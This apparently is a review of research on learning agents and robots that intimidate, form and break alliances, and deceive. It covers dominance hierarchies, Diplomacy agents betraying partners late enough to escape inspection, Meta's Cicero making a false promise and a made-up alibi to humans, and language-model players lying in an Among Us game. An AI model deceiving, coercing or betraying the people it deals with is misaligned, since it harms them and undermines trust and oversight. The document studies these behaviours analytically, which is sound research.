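In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained groups of six agents to play Chicken, a version of the hawk-dove game. In every episode the software pairs the agents at random, and both members of a pair simultaneously choose hawk or dove. The table shows what an agent earns.

| | Rival plays dove | Rival plays hawk |
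|---|---|---|
| Agent plays dove | 0 | −2 |
| Agent plays hawk | 5 | −10 |

Each agent has its own neural network and trains with PPO only against the other five members of its group. An agent observes only a number that identifies its rival. No reward term depends on rank.

Against a rival that plays hawk with probability h, a hawk averages

5(1 − h) − 10h = 5 − 15h

and a dove averages −2h. Playing hawk is therefore better as long as h is below 5/13, or about 38%. If both members of a pair play hawk exactly that often, neither can gain by changing, but the balance is unstable. Suppose one of them drifts up to 45% by chance. The other now does better as a dove, and the more often it plays dove, the more the first gains by playing hawk. A small accident early in training can grow into a fixed arrangement, and because the agents can tell their rivals apart, each pair can reach its own.

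Rachum and colleagues define an agent's aggressiveness towards a rival as the share of their meetings in which it plays hawk. They count one agent as dominant over another if its aggressiveness is more than 0.55 higher than the other's, for example when one plays hawk in 90% of their meetings and the other in 10%. A group's hierarchy is the set of dominance relations among its 15 pairs.

The 300 trained groups settled on 248 different hierarchies. That is close to the number expected if each group's hierarchy had been drawn at random from the 720 possible rankings of six agents, so an agent's rank was probably due to chance during training. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. If a coin toss had settled each pair separately, about 98% of the hierarchies would have contained one. An agent that dominates one rival evidently tends to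 dominate others too, probably because each agent uses a single network for all its rivals, so a successful hawk move against one makes it more likely to play hawk against the rest.

In a settled pair, the dominant agent earns 5 and the subordinate loses 2, an average of 1.5 each. Two agents that always played dove would earn nothing. The agent at the bottom of a ranking loses 2 in every round, more than the average of 0.77 it would lose if every agent played hawk 38% of the time. But it can't do better by switching to hawk on its own, because it would then lose 10.

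### Yielding to a number

This game is on the lowest step of the physical scale, with no space, bodies or displays. Rivals choose at the same moment, so a subordinate cannot react to a threat. It plays dove because training adjusted its network after earlier rounds in which it played hawk against that number and lost 10, so the remembered outcome works rather like a reputation.

Rachum and colleagues tested how much this depends on recognising the rival. They trained ten groups at each of 11 noise levels, with higher levels replacing the rival's number with a random one in more episodes. Differences in aggressiveness shrank as agents identified their rivals less reliably. In early experiments with faster learning, the hierarchies also became unstable, and agents that seemed to have settled at one rank later moved to another.

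A hierarchy could also persist after most of its members were replaced. Rachum and colleagues took groups that had settled, kept up to four of the six agents, and replaced the rest with untrained agents, each of which took the number of the agent it replaced. When two agents stayed and four were replaced, a median of 80% of the relationships among the new agents matched those among the agents they had replaced.

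This result seems odd because no veteran takes part when two newcomers meet. Rachum and colleagues explain that each agent stores part of the hierarchy in its network and punishes any subordinate that plays hawk against it. That explains how a newcomer learns whether it ranks above or below a veteran, but not how it learns its rank relative to another newcomer.

The newcomers probably generalised from how the veterans treated them. Veterans give way to a newcomer given a high-ranking agent's old number, so it may learn to play hawk against everyone. If the newcomers ended up ranked by how many of the two veterans yielded to them, with ties broken at random, the new order would match the old one in 75% of pairs on average, which is close to the reported figure.

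If robots behaved the same way, an operator who replaced four of six machines would see much of the old pecking order return, as long as the new machines inherited the old identification numbers. Giving them new numbers might prevent this.

### Hawks and doves crossing a grid

Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, studied a similar conflict in a grid world. Two agents start at the edges of a 64-by-64 grid, and each has to reach the opposite side. In one version they face each other, and in the other their paths cross at a right angle. An agent receives a reward for arriving, a large penalty for hitting the other agent or leaving the grid on the wrong side, and a small penalty for every step. Each agent observes both agents' current and recent positions.

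One agent learned to go straight and the other learned to work around it, although both had the same rewards, the same learning method and symmetrical starting positions. The second agent stepped aside first when they faced each other, and waited for the other to pass when their paths crossed.

Which agent took which role was arbitrary. Reddi and Vinnicombe found that whichever agent first discovered the reward for arriving became the one that went straight. It then cut wasted steps from its route, while the other learned to avoid it.

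The rewards explain why the agents did not settle on avoiding each other. An agent earns the most by going straight while the other avoids it, somewhat less by avoiding, and by far the least in a collision. If both avoided, either could save time by going straight instead, and the other would then earn less if it also went straight.

When two hawks meet, they collide, which ends the episode and gives both the large penalty. This follows from the rewards, but Reddi and Vinnicombe do not report a trial that pairs two trained hawks. Outside the laboratory, this could easily happen if a company trained two delivery robots together and then copied the faster one's policy to its whole fleet. The copies would collide, as happened with copies of the drones that Geles and colleagues trained alone.

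It is unclear whether the avoiding agent yields to a threat. It can see the hawk coming, so it may be reacting to the hawk's movements. But because the starting positions were the same in every episode, it may have learned a detour that it would also take on an empty grid. Removing the hawk, or stopping it halfway, would distinguish the two explanations. Reddi and Vinnicombe don't describe such a test or say how many training runs ended in these roles.

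### Guarding a patch of apples

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), agents in a grid world learned to drive rivals away from a resource. Twelve agents collect apples, which grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. The chance of regrowth is 10% per step with more than four apples close by, 1% with one or two, and zero with none, so agents that strip an area bare get no more apples from it until the next episode.

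Each agent can also fire a "time-out beam" that removes any agent in its path for 25 of the episode's 1,000 steps. The beam does not directly change the score of the shooter or the target, but the target cannot collect apples while it is away.

At first the agents learned to stop firing, because apples were plentiful and firing took time. As they became better at harvesting, they began to strip the map of apples. At the low point they collected fewer than half as many apples per episode as at the start, when they moved at random. After about 1,500 episodes, they learned to fire at rivals to put them in time-out, where they couldn't take the last apples. The agents then fired more and more, even when apples were less scarce. The harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its original level, because fewer agents were harvesting at any one time.

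In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire a beam. It kept to a small part of the map, used the beam to drive the others out, and collected more apples than they did. The unarmed agents exhausted the apples on the rest of the map, while the armed one could let its own patch grow back.

The shape of the map also influenced which agents could exclude others. When all twelve agents had beams, rewards became more unequal if walls divided the map into regions with a single entrance each. The first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the apples for a long time. If one region was also richer than the others, the other agents never caught up. With more entrances or no walls, learning early gave no lasting advantage. A single robot may therefore be more likely to monopolize a charging dock in a dead-end corridor than a dock in the middle of a hall.

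The beam removes an agent by force. It intimidates only if agents learn to keep out of a territory because they expect to be hit. Perolat and colleagues did not measure whether this happened. In their main experiment, agents spent more and more time in time-out as training went on, which suggests that the shooters relied on force at least as much as on the threat of it. Researchers could test for intimidation by disarming a trained guard and seeing whether its neighbours still stay away.

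More recent work has the same limitation. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) measures aggression in two related games by how often agents use the "FIRE" action. The agents belong to a network and care to varying degrees about their neighbours. After an initial period of random exploration, the agents with the most connections tended to be among the least aggressive, but most of them later fired heavily for a time. The number of shots therefore depends on when they are counted, and it doesn't show whether any agent backed off.

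### Cars that make drivers brake

The evidence of yielding to a visible manoeuvre is better when the one who yields is a person. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, designed a self-driving car that takes account of how its own movements will change what a human driver does. Its planner solves two problems, one inside the other:

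- driver's predicted response = the action that maximises the driver's reward, given the car's plan
- car's plan = the plan that maximises the car's reward, given the driver's predicted response

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car needs to change lanes next to a human driver. Merging behind the driver loses the car 3 points for the delay. Merging ahead loses it nothing if the driver brakes and 100 points if they crash. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle predicts that the driver will keep going, so it merges behind. The new planner calculates that the driver would lose 1 point by braking and 100 in a crash, so it predicts braking, and merges ahead.

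A poster by Sadigh and colleagues shows this same contrast between a car that merges behind a human driver and one that merges ahead because it predicts the human will brake. The car also blocked two lanes to get a driver to move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get the other driver to go first. Sadigh and colleagues did not program any of these manoeuvres by hand. Their user study suggests that the car can make people respond as planned.

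Backing up is an invitation, but merging ahead fits the definition of mild intimidation when the driver brakes to avoid a crash. Some drivers may have slowed down out of courtesy instead. A driver who lets a car in when there is no danger has not been threatened, so telling the two motives apart would require varying the danger.

Only part of this system involves learning. Sadigh and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, to model what drivers try to achieve and avoid. The training data came from a driving simulator, according to *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a chapter on this line of research in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020). The car then used the driver model to calculate its manoeuvres. Its behaviour is not emergent in the strict sense, because it did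 not discover by trial and error that drivers yield. The buyers in Alon and colleagues' study similarly planned their bluffs by simulating the seller.

Like those bluffs, a planned threat can work at a first meeting, but its safety depends on how accurately the planner models the driver. With the invented numbers, if one driver in twenty fails to notice the car in time, merging ahead loses 5 points on average and merging behind is the better choice. A planner that assumes an attentive driver would still merge ahead. The chapter's goal is to use the car's influence to make traffic safer, but a car rewarded only for arriving early could use the same calculation.

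### Aggression by design

Some robots threaten one another because engineers programmed them to. Richard Vaughan and colleagues published an early example in 2000, and *Rage Amongst the Machines* (Zuluaga, 2005) describes and extends it. Robots carry goods through an office building whose corridors and doorways are too narrow for two to pass. When two robots meet head-on, each selects a level of aggression and displays it through its movements, and the robot with the lower level backs off. The contest needs no radio or special sensors, and the robots never escalate to a real fight.

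Vaughan and colleagues tried setting each robot's aggression level at random, by a fixed ranking, and by how much free space the robot could see. With all three methods, the robots moved more goods than they did without contests, but neither the ranking nor the free-space method did better than the random one. The robots benefited from one of them giving way, but it made little difference which one did. This may be why an arbitrary ranking also works well for most of Rachum and colleagues' agents.

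Under Zuluaga's rule, a robot became more aggressive the longer it had spent in the narrow stretch, so the robot that was already most of the way through tended to win. The rule worked better than random aggression in some simulated buildings, and it also worked on real robots.

Like the lights of the foraging clones, these displays stayed honest because the robots shared a goal and none gained anything for itself by exaggerating.

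Mitra and Shell, in *Cost, Precision, and Task Structure in Aggression-based Arbitration for Minimalist Robot Cooperation*, demonstrate such contests with simple physical robots. Two round robots, each 33 centimetres across, meet in a passage about 53 centimetres wide. Each displays aggression by backing up and driving forward until it bumps into the other. The farther a robot has come through the passage, the less it backs up, so the one that has come farther gradually pushes the other out.

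If the robots meet in the middle, they are about equally aggressive and the contest takes a long time. A fixed ranking then saves time, but in simulations with some combinations of route lengths, the lower-ranked robot met the higher-ranked one at every attempt and never got through, while the higher-ranked robot completed more than 15 laps.

Mitra and Shell also programmed a robot to give up as soon as it lost ground in an exchange. The first exchange predicted the result of the full contest about 90% of the time. This robot could yield in response to what its rival was doing at that moment, which the agents in the game of Chicken could not do.

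Wheeler and de Bourcier (1995), in *How Not to Murder Your Neighbor*, studied aggressive signals among simulated animals that compete for food. In a related experiment, described in de Bourcier and Wheeler's *Aggressive Signaling Meets Adaptive Receiving*, the researchers gave the animals a way to threaten, and a form of artificial evolution determined each animal's strategy for using it. The behaviour therefore falls between the programmed contests and the learned hierarchies.

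### Extortion

An agent can also use threats to change what its rival learns. The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents choose in every round to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player can adopt a fixed rule that guarantees it a larger share of any gains. Suppose agent X follows this rule:

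| What happened in the last round | Chance that X cooperates now |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| X cooperated, Y defected | 1/2 |
| X defected, Y cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

In the long run, whatever X earns above 1 per round will be three times what Y earns above 1. The average rewards depend on how often Y cooperates:

| Y cooperates | Y's average reward | X's average reward |
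|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

X punishes defection by cooperating less afterwards, so Y earns more the more it cooperates. If Y learns only by increasing its own reward, it will eventually give in and cooperate all the time, earning 1.91, although it would earn 3 if X did the same.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would not easily lead X to this rule, because X would treat Y's current behaviour as part of its environment and find that defecting earns more right away. To discover extortion, X has to account for how its actions will change Y's later policy, an approach called opponent shaping.

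One such algorithm, LOLA, adjusts an agent's policy partly based on how that policy will affect the rival's next update. Another, M-FOS, treats the rival's entire training as one long game and learns from many such games. Lu and colleagues introduced M-FOS in 2022 and reported that it learned to extort its rival in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Rachum and colleagues suggest trying both algorithms in their own game in future work. An agent might then behave aggressively early on to teach the others to rank it highly.

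The prisoner's dilemma is again an abstract game, and extortion in it works only on a rival that adapts. If Y refuses to cooperate, X also earns 1, and if X is still learning, X may be the one that gives in. X also has to repeat the rival's whole course of training many times to learn from it. That would be hard with strangers' robots in a warehouse, but much easier if X's designers could buy the same robots and let them learn in a simulator.

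### Threats and table legs

One can object that "intimidation" is a human interpretation of much simpler behavior. A robot vacuum cleaner may learn to steer around a table leg it has bumped into, but nobody would say the table leg intimidates it. The subordinate agents in Chicken and the avoiding agent on the grid may likewise have learned to avoid whatever led to losses in the past.

A common reply is that the yielding agent's response defines intimidation. On this view, an agent is intimidated if it gives way because continuing would harm it, whether or not its rival meant to frighten it, just as functional deception requires no intention to deceive. It also doesn't matter that the yielding agent learned from past losses, since a driver who brakes for a merging car likewise relies on knowing what crashes do.

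This answers the complaint about intention, but it doesn't exclude the table leg, because the vacuum cleaner responds in the same way. A table leg stays where it is whether or not anything avoids it, whereas the aggression in Rachum and colleagues' game lasts because the rival yields. Playing hawk there earns an agent more than playing dove only while its rival plays hawk less than 38% of the time. It seems reasonable to require both that one agent yields because of expected harm and that the other presses on because its rival yields.

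The hierarchies meet both conditions, though without any threatening display. The self-driving car meets the second, since it merges ahead only when it predicts the driver will brake. The second condition probably holds on the grid, because the agent going straight would keep crashing if the other agent did not move. But nobody has shown that the other agent still responds to the danger.

It also matters whether an agent yields because it remembers a rival or because of how the rival is acting, since the two can be exploited in different ways. A robot that yields to a rival's identification number may keep yielding long after that rival's motors have worn out. A robot that watches how its rival moves could notice the weakness, but a weakened rival that can still rush at the dock could bluff it.

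## Do agents form coalitions, and do they break them?

An agent too weak to threaten a rival alone might manage it with a partner, if the partner stays loyal. Learning agents with separate rewards have mostly failed to form such alliances by themselves. They did better when designers gave them enforceable contracts or trained them on partly shared rewards. The most detailed evidence on alliance and betrayal comes from the board game Diplomacy, where agents have no bodies. The best example in simulated physics dates from 2020.

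### Teams and coalitions

Much research on "coalitions" is about teams. *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes units in the video game StarCraft that split into small groups, so that two of them draw enemy fire while the rest attack. All the units fight on the same side, and none could gain by changing sides.

In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026), the experimenters chose the coalitions. They divided twelve learning agents into three groups of four and gave each agent a higher reward when its group mostly made the same choice. After 10,000 episodes they swapped two agents between groups. This changed the rewards, so the agents changed partners and had to learn to coordinate with the new ones.

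Agents with separate rewards have a harder problem, because they have to find a partner, agree on how to share the gains, and turn down better offers from outsiders.

### Three robots and a prize of 6

Suppose a delivery earns 6 points and takes exactly two robots to carry. Any two of robots A, B and C can take the job if they agree on how to divide the points, and the robot left out earns nothing.

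A and B start with 3 points each, and C has none. C offers A 4 points and keeps 2, so both gain. B now has nothing, but it can offer C 3 points to switch partners. That leaves A out, so A makes B a better offer, and the cycle continues without end. Sharing the points equally among all three doesn't stop this, because any two robots can leave and get 3 each instead of 2.

In fact, no split is safe. If a, b and c are the robots' shares, each pair must already have at least 6 points between them, or they would do better by leaving together:

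a + b ≥ 6,  a + c ≥ 6,  b + c ≥ 6

Adding these up gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 18, so the robots would need at least 9 points, but they have only 6. Game theorists call the set of safe splits the core, and in this game it is empty.

An alliance can still last if its members look ahead. A earns 6 over two deliveries by staying with B. If it leaves B for an offer of 4 on the first delivery, and B and C then shut it out of the second, it earns only 4.

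A simple learner can easily miss the link between betraying a partner and being shut out later. Suppose the robots treat each delivery as a separate game, as the agents that bargained over fruit in Cao and colleagues' study did. When A leaves B to take 4 points instead of 3, the update makes A more likely to accept such offers. When the others then shut A out of the next delivery, the update changes only how A acts in that delivery and doesn't make A less likely to betray a partner again. C earns nothing while it is left out, so it learns to make any offer that another robot will accept. If the designers fixed the split at 3 points each, A and B would have no reason to separate, so the betrayal in this example comes from bargaining over shares.

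### Why independent learners miss good alliances

Alliances can fail even when there is nothing to negotiate. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studies games in which three players compete for a fixed prize of 1 and each chooses between two actions. In Odd One Out, a player who chooses differently from the other two wins the whole prize. In Matching, the player who chooses differently gets nothing and the other two share the prize. In both games, each player gets a third if all three choose the same action.

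Now let C stubbornly make the same choice every time. A and B could gain by working together against it.

| What A and B do | Odd One Out | Matching |
|---|---|---|
| Both copy C | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| Only one copies C | 0 for the copier, 1 for the other | 1/2 for the copier, 0 for the other |
| Neither copies C | 0 each | 1/2 each |

In Matching, A and B earn the most as a pair if both oppose C. But if only A opposes C, A gets nothing. Copying C never earns A less than opposing C, and sometimes earns more. Hughes and colleagues found that both learners ended up copying C, earning a third each, unless they started out at the ideal alliance, with both opposing C.

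In Odd One Out, greed rather than fear causes the failure. A wins everything if it differs from C while B copies C, and B has the same incentive, so both learn to differ from C. C then wins every round, and A and B earn nothing. If A and B had each copied C three-quarters of the time, each would have averaged 3/8.

Hughes and colleagues call a situation an alliance dilemma when, given what the other players do, two players would gain by cooperating but greed or fear gives each a reason not to. They generated 1,000 three-player games at random and found that 54% contained an alliance dilemma for some fixed policy of the third player. The games were tiny and abstract, so the figure doesn't measure how often warehouse robots would face one.

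The next game, Gifting, takes more steps. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player gives one of these chips to a rival or throws it away. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins, and tied winners share the prize. Two players that give each other their chips beat the third and each earn half the prize. However, either could do better by accepting gifts and giving none.

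Three independent learners soon stopped giving and threw all their chips away, which left them with a third each. Hughes and colleagues then replaced one learner with a program that copied the actions of one of the other two. That learner found that the program returned its gifts, and the two formed a winning pair. Independent learners could therefore ally with a partner that already returned favours, but they did not learn to return favours among themselves.

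### What contracts changed

Hughes and colleagues then let agents sign contracts. On every turn, each agent could name a partner, an action it wanted from that partner and an action it promised in return. If two agents proposed the same contract, the software forced both to carry it out. When only two of the three agents could sign contracts, they learned to exchange chips and beat the third. When all three could, they competed for partners, and their rewards fluctuated during training as different pairs came out ahead.

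These agents learned whom to deal with and what to trade. They did not have to learn to keep promises, because the software prevented them from breaking any.

In another version, an agent could break a contract, but it lost 1 point, as much as the whole prize, if it did not deliver within six steps. Early in training, the agents acted at random, broke most of their contracts by accident, and would have learned never to sign one, so the designers also made them propose randomly chosen contracts at least half the time. At first the agents mostly signed agreements to throw chips away. Later they discovered contracts to exchange chips and formed pairs that shut out the third player, although they gave fewer chips than when the software enforced every promise.

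A warehouse operator could provide something similar by recording agreements between robots and deducting reward from those that break them. This system would also help two robots agree to keep a third away from the dock, so the operator would have to decide which agreements to enforce.

### Training agents to tell friends from rivals

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, gave agents no contracts. During training, he made them share rewards in proportions that changed from one episode to the next. Agent i learned from the sum

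Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ · rⱼ

where rⱼ is what agent j earned in the game and Tᵢⱼ is how much agent i cares about it. In one episode, for instance, A's weights might be 0.6 for itself, 0.4 for B and 0 for C. If A earned 1 point and B earned 4, A would learn from a reward of 2.2.

The agents saw only noisy versions of these reward-sharing weights, with more noise for some agents than for others. An agent that could not tell from the weights it saw whether another was a friend had to judge by the other's behaviour. For the tests, Baker removed all reward sharing, so that each agent received only its own reward, and told the agents this.

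Baker started with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Selfishly trained agents always defected. Agents trained on changing, uncertain friendships cooperated with one another, but defected more often against an opponent that always defected. When he gave both agents the same imprecise information about their friendship in training, they always defected. This supports his explanation that agents learn to respond to one another's behaviour when they know different things about their friendship.

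The agents also formed something like reputations. In a three-agent version, one agent watched the others play and met one of them only in the final round. It defected more often if it had seen that agent defect earlier. In Rachum and colleagues' hierarchies, by contrast, each pair learned only from its own fights.

Baker tested alliances in a game for five players called Prisoner's Buddy. Each player picks another player or sits out. Two that pick each other earn 2 each. If A picks B and B doesn't pick A, A loses 2 and B gains 1. When B does pick A, A earns 2 by picking B, compared with 1 by sitting out. If B picks A with probability q, picking B therefore changes A's reward on average by

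q · 1 − (1 − q) · 2 = 3q − 2

This is positive only when q is above two-thirds. A random player with four others to choose from picks A at most a quarter of the time, which probably explains why selfish learners stopped picking anyone and earned nothing.

Agents trained with shared rewards formed pairs, many of which lasted for most of an episode even though agents had an incentive to leave. If A drops B for a new partner while B still picks A, A earns 3 that round and B loses 2.

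### Two against one in a physics simulation

In Baker's last environment, Oasis, agents have simulated bodies that they move by applying force. Three agents share one source of food. Each loses one unit of health per step, and the food restores 2.1 to 2.7 units in total, enough for two agents but not three. An agent can attack another that is close by and in front of it, which removes 5 of the target's 20 units of health. Agents earn 1 point for every step they survive and lose 100 when they die. A dead agent returns at the edge of the area after 100 steps.

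Among selfishly trained agents, deaths were common and fairly evenly spread. With Baker's training there were fewer deaths, and one agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. Baker takes this as a sign that two agents had formed a coalition and mostly kept the third away from the food.

That reading is plausible, but the death counts don't show how loyal the pair was. Two agents already at the food might attack whoever arrives from the edge without recognising each other as partners. Baker describes a good test, which is whether an agent stands by a partner hurt in a fight or switches to the healthy outsider, but he reports no results for that choice.

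Baker's design also influenced the coalitions. In training, he repeatedly sorted the agents into random groups and rewarded them for one another's success. He found that this sorting made alliances in Prisoner's Buddy more stable. The agents in that game also had four free turns before each scored round, in which they could settle on partners without penalty. Nobody programmed the agents to pick a particular partner or attack the third agent, and their rewards were separate when he tested them. Training therefore rewarded cooperation within a group, and cooperation between selfish agents emerged from it.

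The alliances were still imperfect. When Baker trained two agents as a permanent team against the third, they controlled the food more reliably and earned more. Learning was also slow, as a thousand training iterations in Oasis took about 3.8 million episodes, far more than engineers could run on real robots. And although the bodies moved by simulated physics, an attack was a command that reduced health and could not miss or knock the attacker over.

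### Keeping and breaking agreements in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and a player needs 18 of the 34 supply centres to win (*Should I Trust You?*, 2025). Players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. One player's unit can support another's attack, so players advance more easily with allies. But promises aren't binding, and only one player can win outright.

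Agents that play Diplomacy have no bodies. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), which covers agents trained on the version where players can't talk to each other, describes Diplomacy as "a very abstract game" and expresses doubt that real situations could be reduced to its level.

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, stopped training those agents, which had learned from human games and then by reinforcement learning. They added software that simulated how the game would continue under various agreements and proposed those that benefited both sides. One system let two agents agree to leave each other's territory alone, and another let them agree on exact moves for the next turn. Agents that agreed on exact moves won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not negotiate.

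Honest negotiators did badly against agents that broke agreements. The more sophisticated of these "deviators" made an agreement, assumed that the partner would keep it, and then looked for the best move to exploit that. They won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

Kramár and colleagues then added agents that punish. Once a partner breaks an agreement, a punishing agent chooses its moves for the rest of the game to maximise

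(its own chance of winning) − (the deviator's chance of winning)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one move gives the punisher a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 30%, while another gives them 18% and 20%. An ordinary agent would choose the first move because its own chance is higher. The punisher subtracts the deviator's chance from its own, which gives −10 points for the first move and −2 for the second, so it chooses the second. This lowers its own chance by 2 points and the deviator's by 10. When most players punished in this way, the deviators won less often than the punishers.

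To test whether a deviator could adapt, Kramár and colleagues built one that kept every agreement until breaking its word would bring a large enough gain and the other players were too weak to retaliate much. They tuned both thresholds against six punishers. Under the best settings with peace agreements, this deviator kept 99.8% of its agreements. In games where it did break one, it did so on turn 82 of 101 on average, and it won 53% of those games.

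The 53% makes betrayal look more profitable than it was. The deviator waited for strong positions before it betrayed anyone, so it would probably have won many of those games anyway. Across all games, it won only 1.7% more often than the punishers. A high rate of honesty can also reveal little about whether an agent will betray others. The deviator waited until punishment would hardly matter, so an inspector who checked only the first 80 turns would often find no broken promises.

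Kramár and colleagues programmed the agents to break agreements and to punish, and only the timing of the betrayal came from optimisation, so none of this is emergent betrayal in the strict sense. They also warn that punishing lowers the punisher's own chances, so agents that kept learning might gradually stop punishing.

### Did Cicero deceive its allies?

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, negotiates in ordinary English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that it scored more than double the human average over 40 online games. According to Meta AI, Cicero first plans moves for itself and its partner, then writes several possible messages based on that plan and discards those that don't fit it.

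Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, dispute the description of Cicero by its developers at Meta as "largely honest and helpful". In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England support if anybody invaded there. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it planned the attack before it made the promise. In another exchange, a player asked Cicero where it had been while its servers were down, and it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

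Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured how often players broke promises in 24 games between Cicero and people who knew they might be facing a machine. Cicero won 20 of the games. The researchers used software to extract promised moves from messages and compared them with the moves that followed. The software flagged a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans, 1.2% of human messages to Cicero and 1.5% of messages between humans. The researchers conclude that humans were more deceptive than Cicero.

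That conclusion depends on counting per message, and Cicero sent about twice as many messages per game as a human did. Per game, the rates are nearly the same, with about 1.3 commitments flagged as broken for each Cicero player and 1.4 for each human. About half of the detector's flags were also wrong, and it could not detect a false promise of alliance that named no particular move.

Human players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages to them as lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. These judgments are not reliable evidence of lying, though, because recipients spotted only five of the 45 messages that humans admitted were lies to other humans.

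The two studies are compatible, since Park and colleagues selected striking cases and Wongkamjan and colleagues estimated a rate. Under the functional definition, the North Sea promise was deception, because Cicero benefited when England trusted a false promise. The promise also shows that Meta's filter failed at least once. To establish intention under Ward and co-authors' definition, researchers would have to replay the game with an England that could not react and see whether Cicero still made the promise, which neither study did. The girlfriend remark is weaker evidence of strategy, since a language model could easily have learned such an excuse from human chat.

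It is also doubtful that talking won Cicero many games. Park and colleagues say that repeated deception helped it to a large victory in the game with the North Sea promise. But when Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play one another 180 times, the best form of communication added only about 0.2 supply centres, compared with 2.8 for playing France instead of Russia. Cicero's attempts to persuade humans succeeded 10.9% of the time, about half the rate for humans persuading one another.

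Robots from different makers may have no common language, making them more like players of "gunboat" Diplomacy, who can't talk and have to infer intentions from moves. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the Diplomacy player Markus Zijlstra recalls a gunboat game against Diplodocus, another Meta agent. Early on, the agent moved into one of his home centres, which human players often treat as an act of war, and it finished in an extremely strong position. This one recollection can't show whether the two had any tacit agreement for the agent to break.

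### Physical coalitions since 2025

There is very little evidence from physically situated learners. The closest recent work is *AssemblyGrid v1* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robots on a grid form temporary groups for production steps that need several robots at once. In simple checks, the robots formed these groups within one time step in all 20 trials at each group size. Trained policies had more trouble. Two PPO-based methods made many more failed attempts in the medium-difficulty scenario than in the easy or hard one, and a third, QMIX, rarely succeeded at any level.

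These robots form groups to complete a task, not to defeat or exclude a rival. The benchmark therefore tests whether learners can assemble a group on time, but provides little evidence about whether they would defect from it.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to show robots with separate rewards, real or in simulated physics, learning to team up against another robot. Baker's Oasis is still the closest case, six years later. Racing drones would be a natural place to look, because several compete on the same track. The four drone policies that Geles and colleagues trained together divided the track among themselves, but nobody has reported two drones boxing in a third.

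## What do agents built on language models do when they are given a body?

Most of the agents in the previous sections began with random behaviour and had to learn their tactics in training. A robot that runs on a large language model starts with a model that has already learned bluffs, alibis and false promises from human writing, so it may be able to lie at its first meeting with a rival. Since it did not have to develop these tactics through competition, the question is which situations lead it to use them.

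In three experiments from 2026, language models lied often, in many cases without being told to. Only one experiment gave the models bodies whose movements they could use to deceive, and much of what they did with those bodies followed the designers' instructions.

### Elicited and learned tactics

Suppose a language model controls robot A, and its instructions are to reach the charging dock before its battery runs out. On its first day, A radios B that the dock is broken, and B drives away. The model chose this message with probability

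π(message | prompt, θ)

Here θ stands for the billions of numbers that training has fixed inside the model. The prompt is everything the model receives at that moment, including its instructions, its observations and any notes from earlier encounters. When a weak robot learned to bluff by policy gradients, every encounter changed θ, but in the experiments below only the prompt changes.

Rewards at the dock can't have caused A's lie on the first day, because there haven't been any yet. The situation elicited a tactic the model already had. Suppose instead that A is honest for a week, loses the dock each time, writes itself a note that honesty doesn't work, and then starts to lie. In that case A has learned from the competition, although only its notes have changed.

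Elicited lies are mostly unprogrammed behaviour that comes from human data, though their origin is not always clear because developers usually train language models further after the initial training on text. A designer can discourage a bluff learned in a training game by changing the game so that bluffing no longer earns reward. This does nothing about a lie that comes from the human data, which may appear or disappear with the wording of the prompt.

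### Among Us in Minecraft

In *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026), vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, play the party game Among Us inside Minecraft. Six of the eight players in each match are crewmates, who each have three tasks at fixed places on the map. The other two are imposters, who know each other's identity and try to kill the crewmates without being seen. Anyone who finds a body can report it, which calls all the living players to a meeting. Each may speak up to three times before they vote on whom to eject.

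The crewmates win by ejecting both imposters or by finishing all their tasks, which dead crewmates can continue as ghosts. The imposters win once they are no longer outnumbered, or if the match reaches its limit of 200 steps.

An imposter can lie in meetings, but between them, when nobody can talk, it can deceive only through its physical actions. It can stand at a task station as if it were working, follow a crewmate at a distance that looks harmless, or run from a victim's body before anyone arrives.

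On the four-step scale of physical evidence, this falls between a grid world and a physics simulation. Players move through a continuous three-dimensional building whose walls block the view, so what they can see depends on where they are standing. But the model only chooses where to go and what to do. Its choice becomes a short program, and a standard navigation library moves the player, so the model needs no motor skills.

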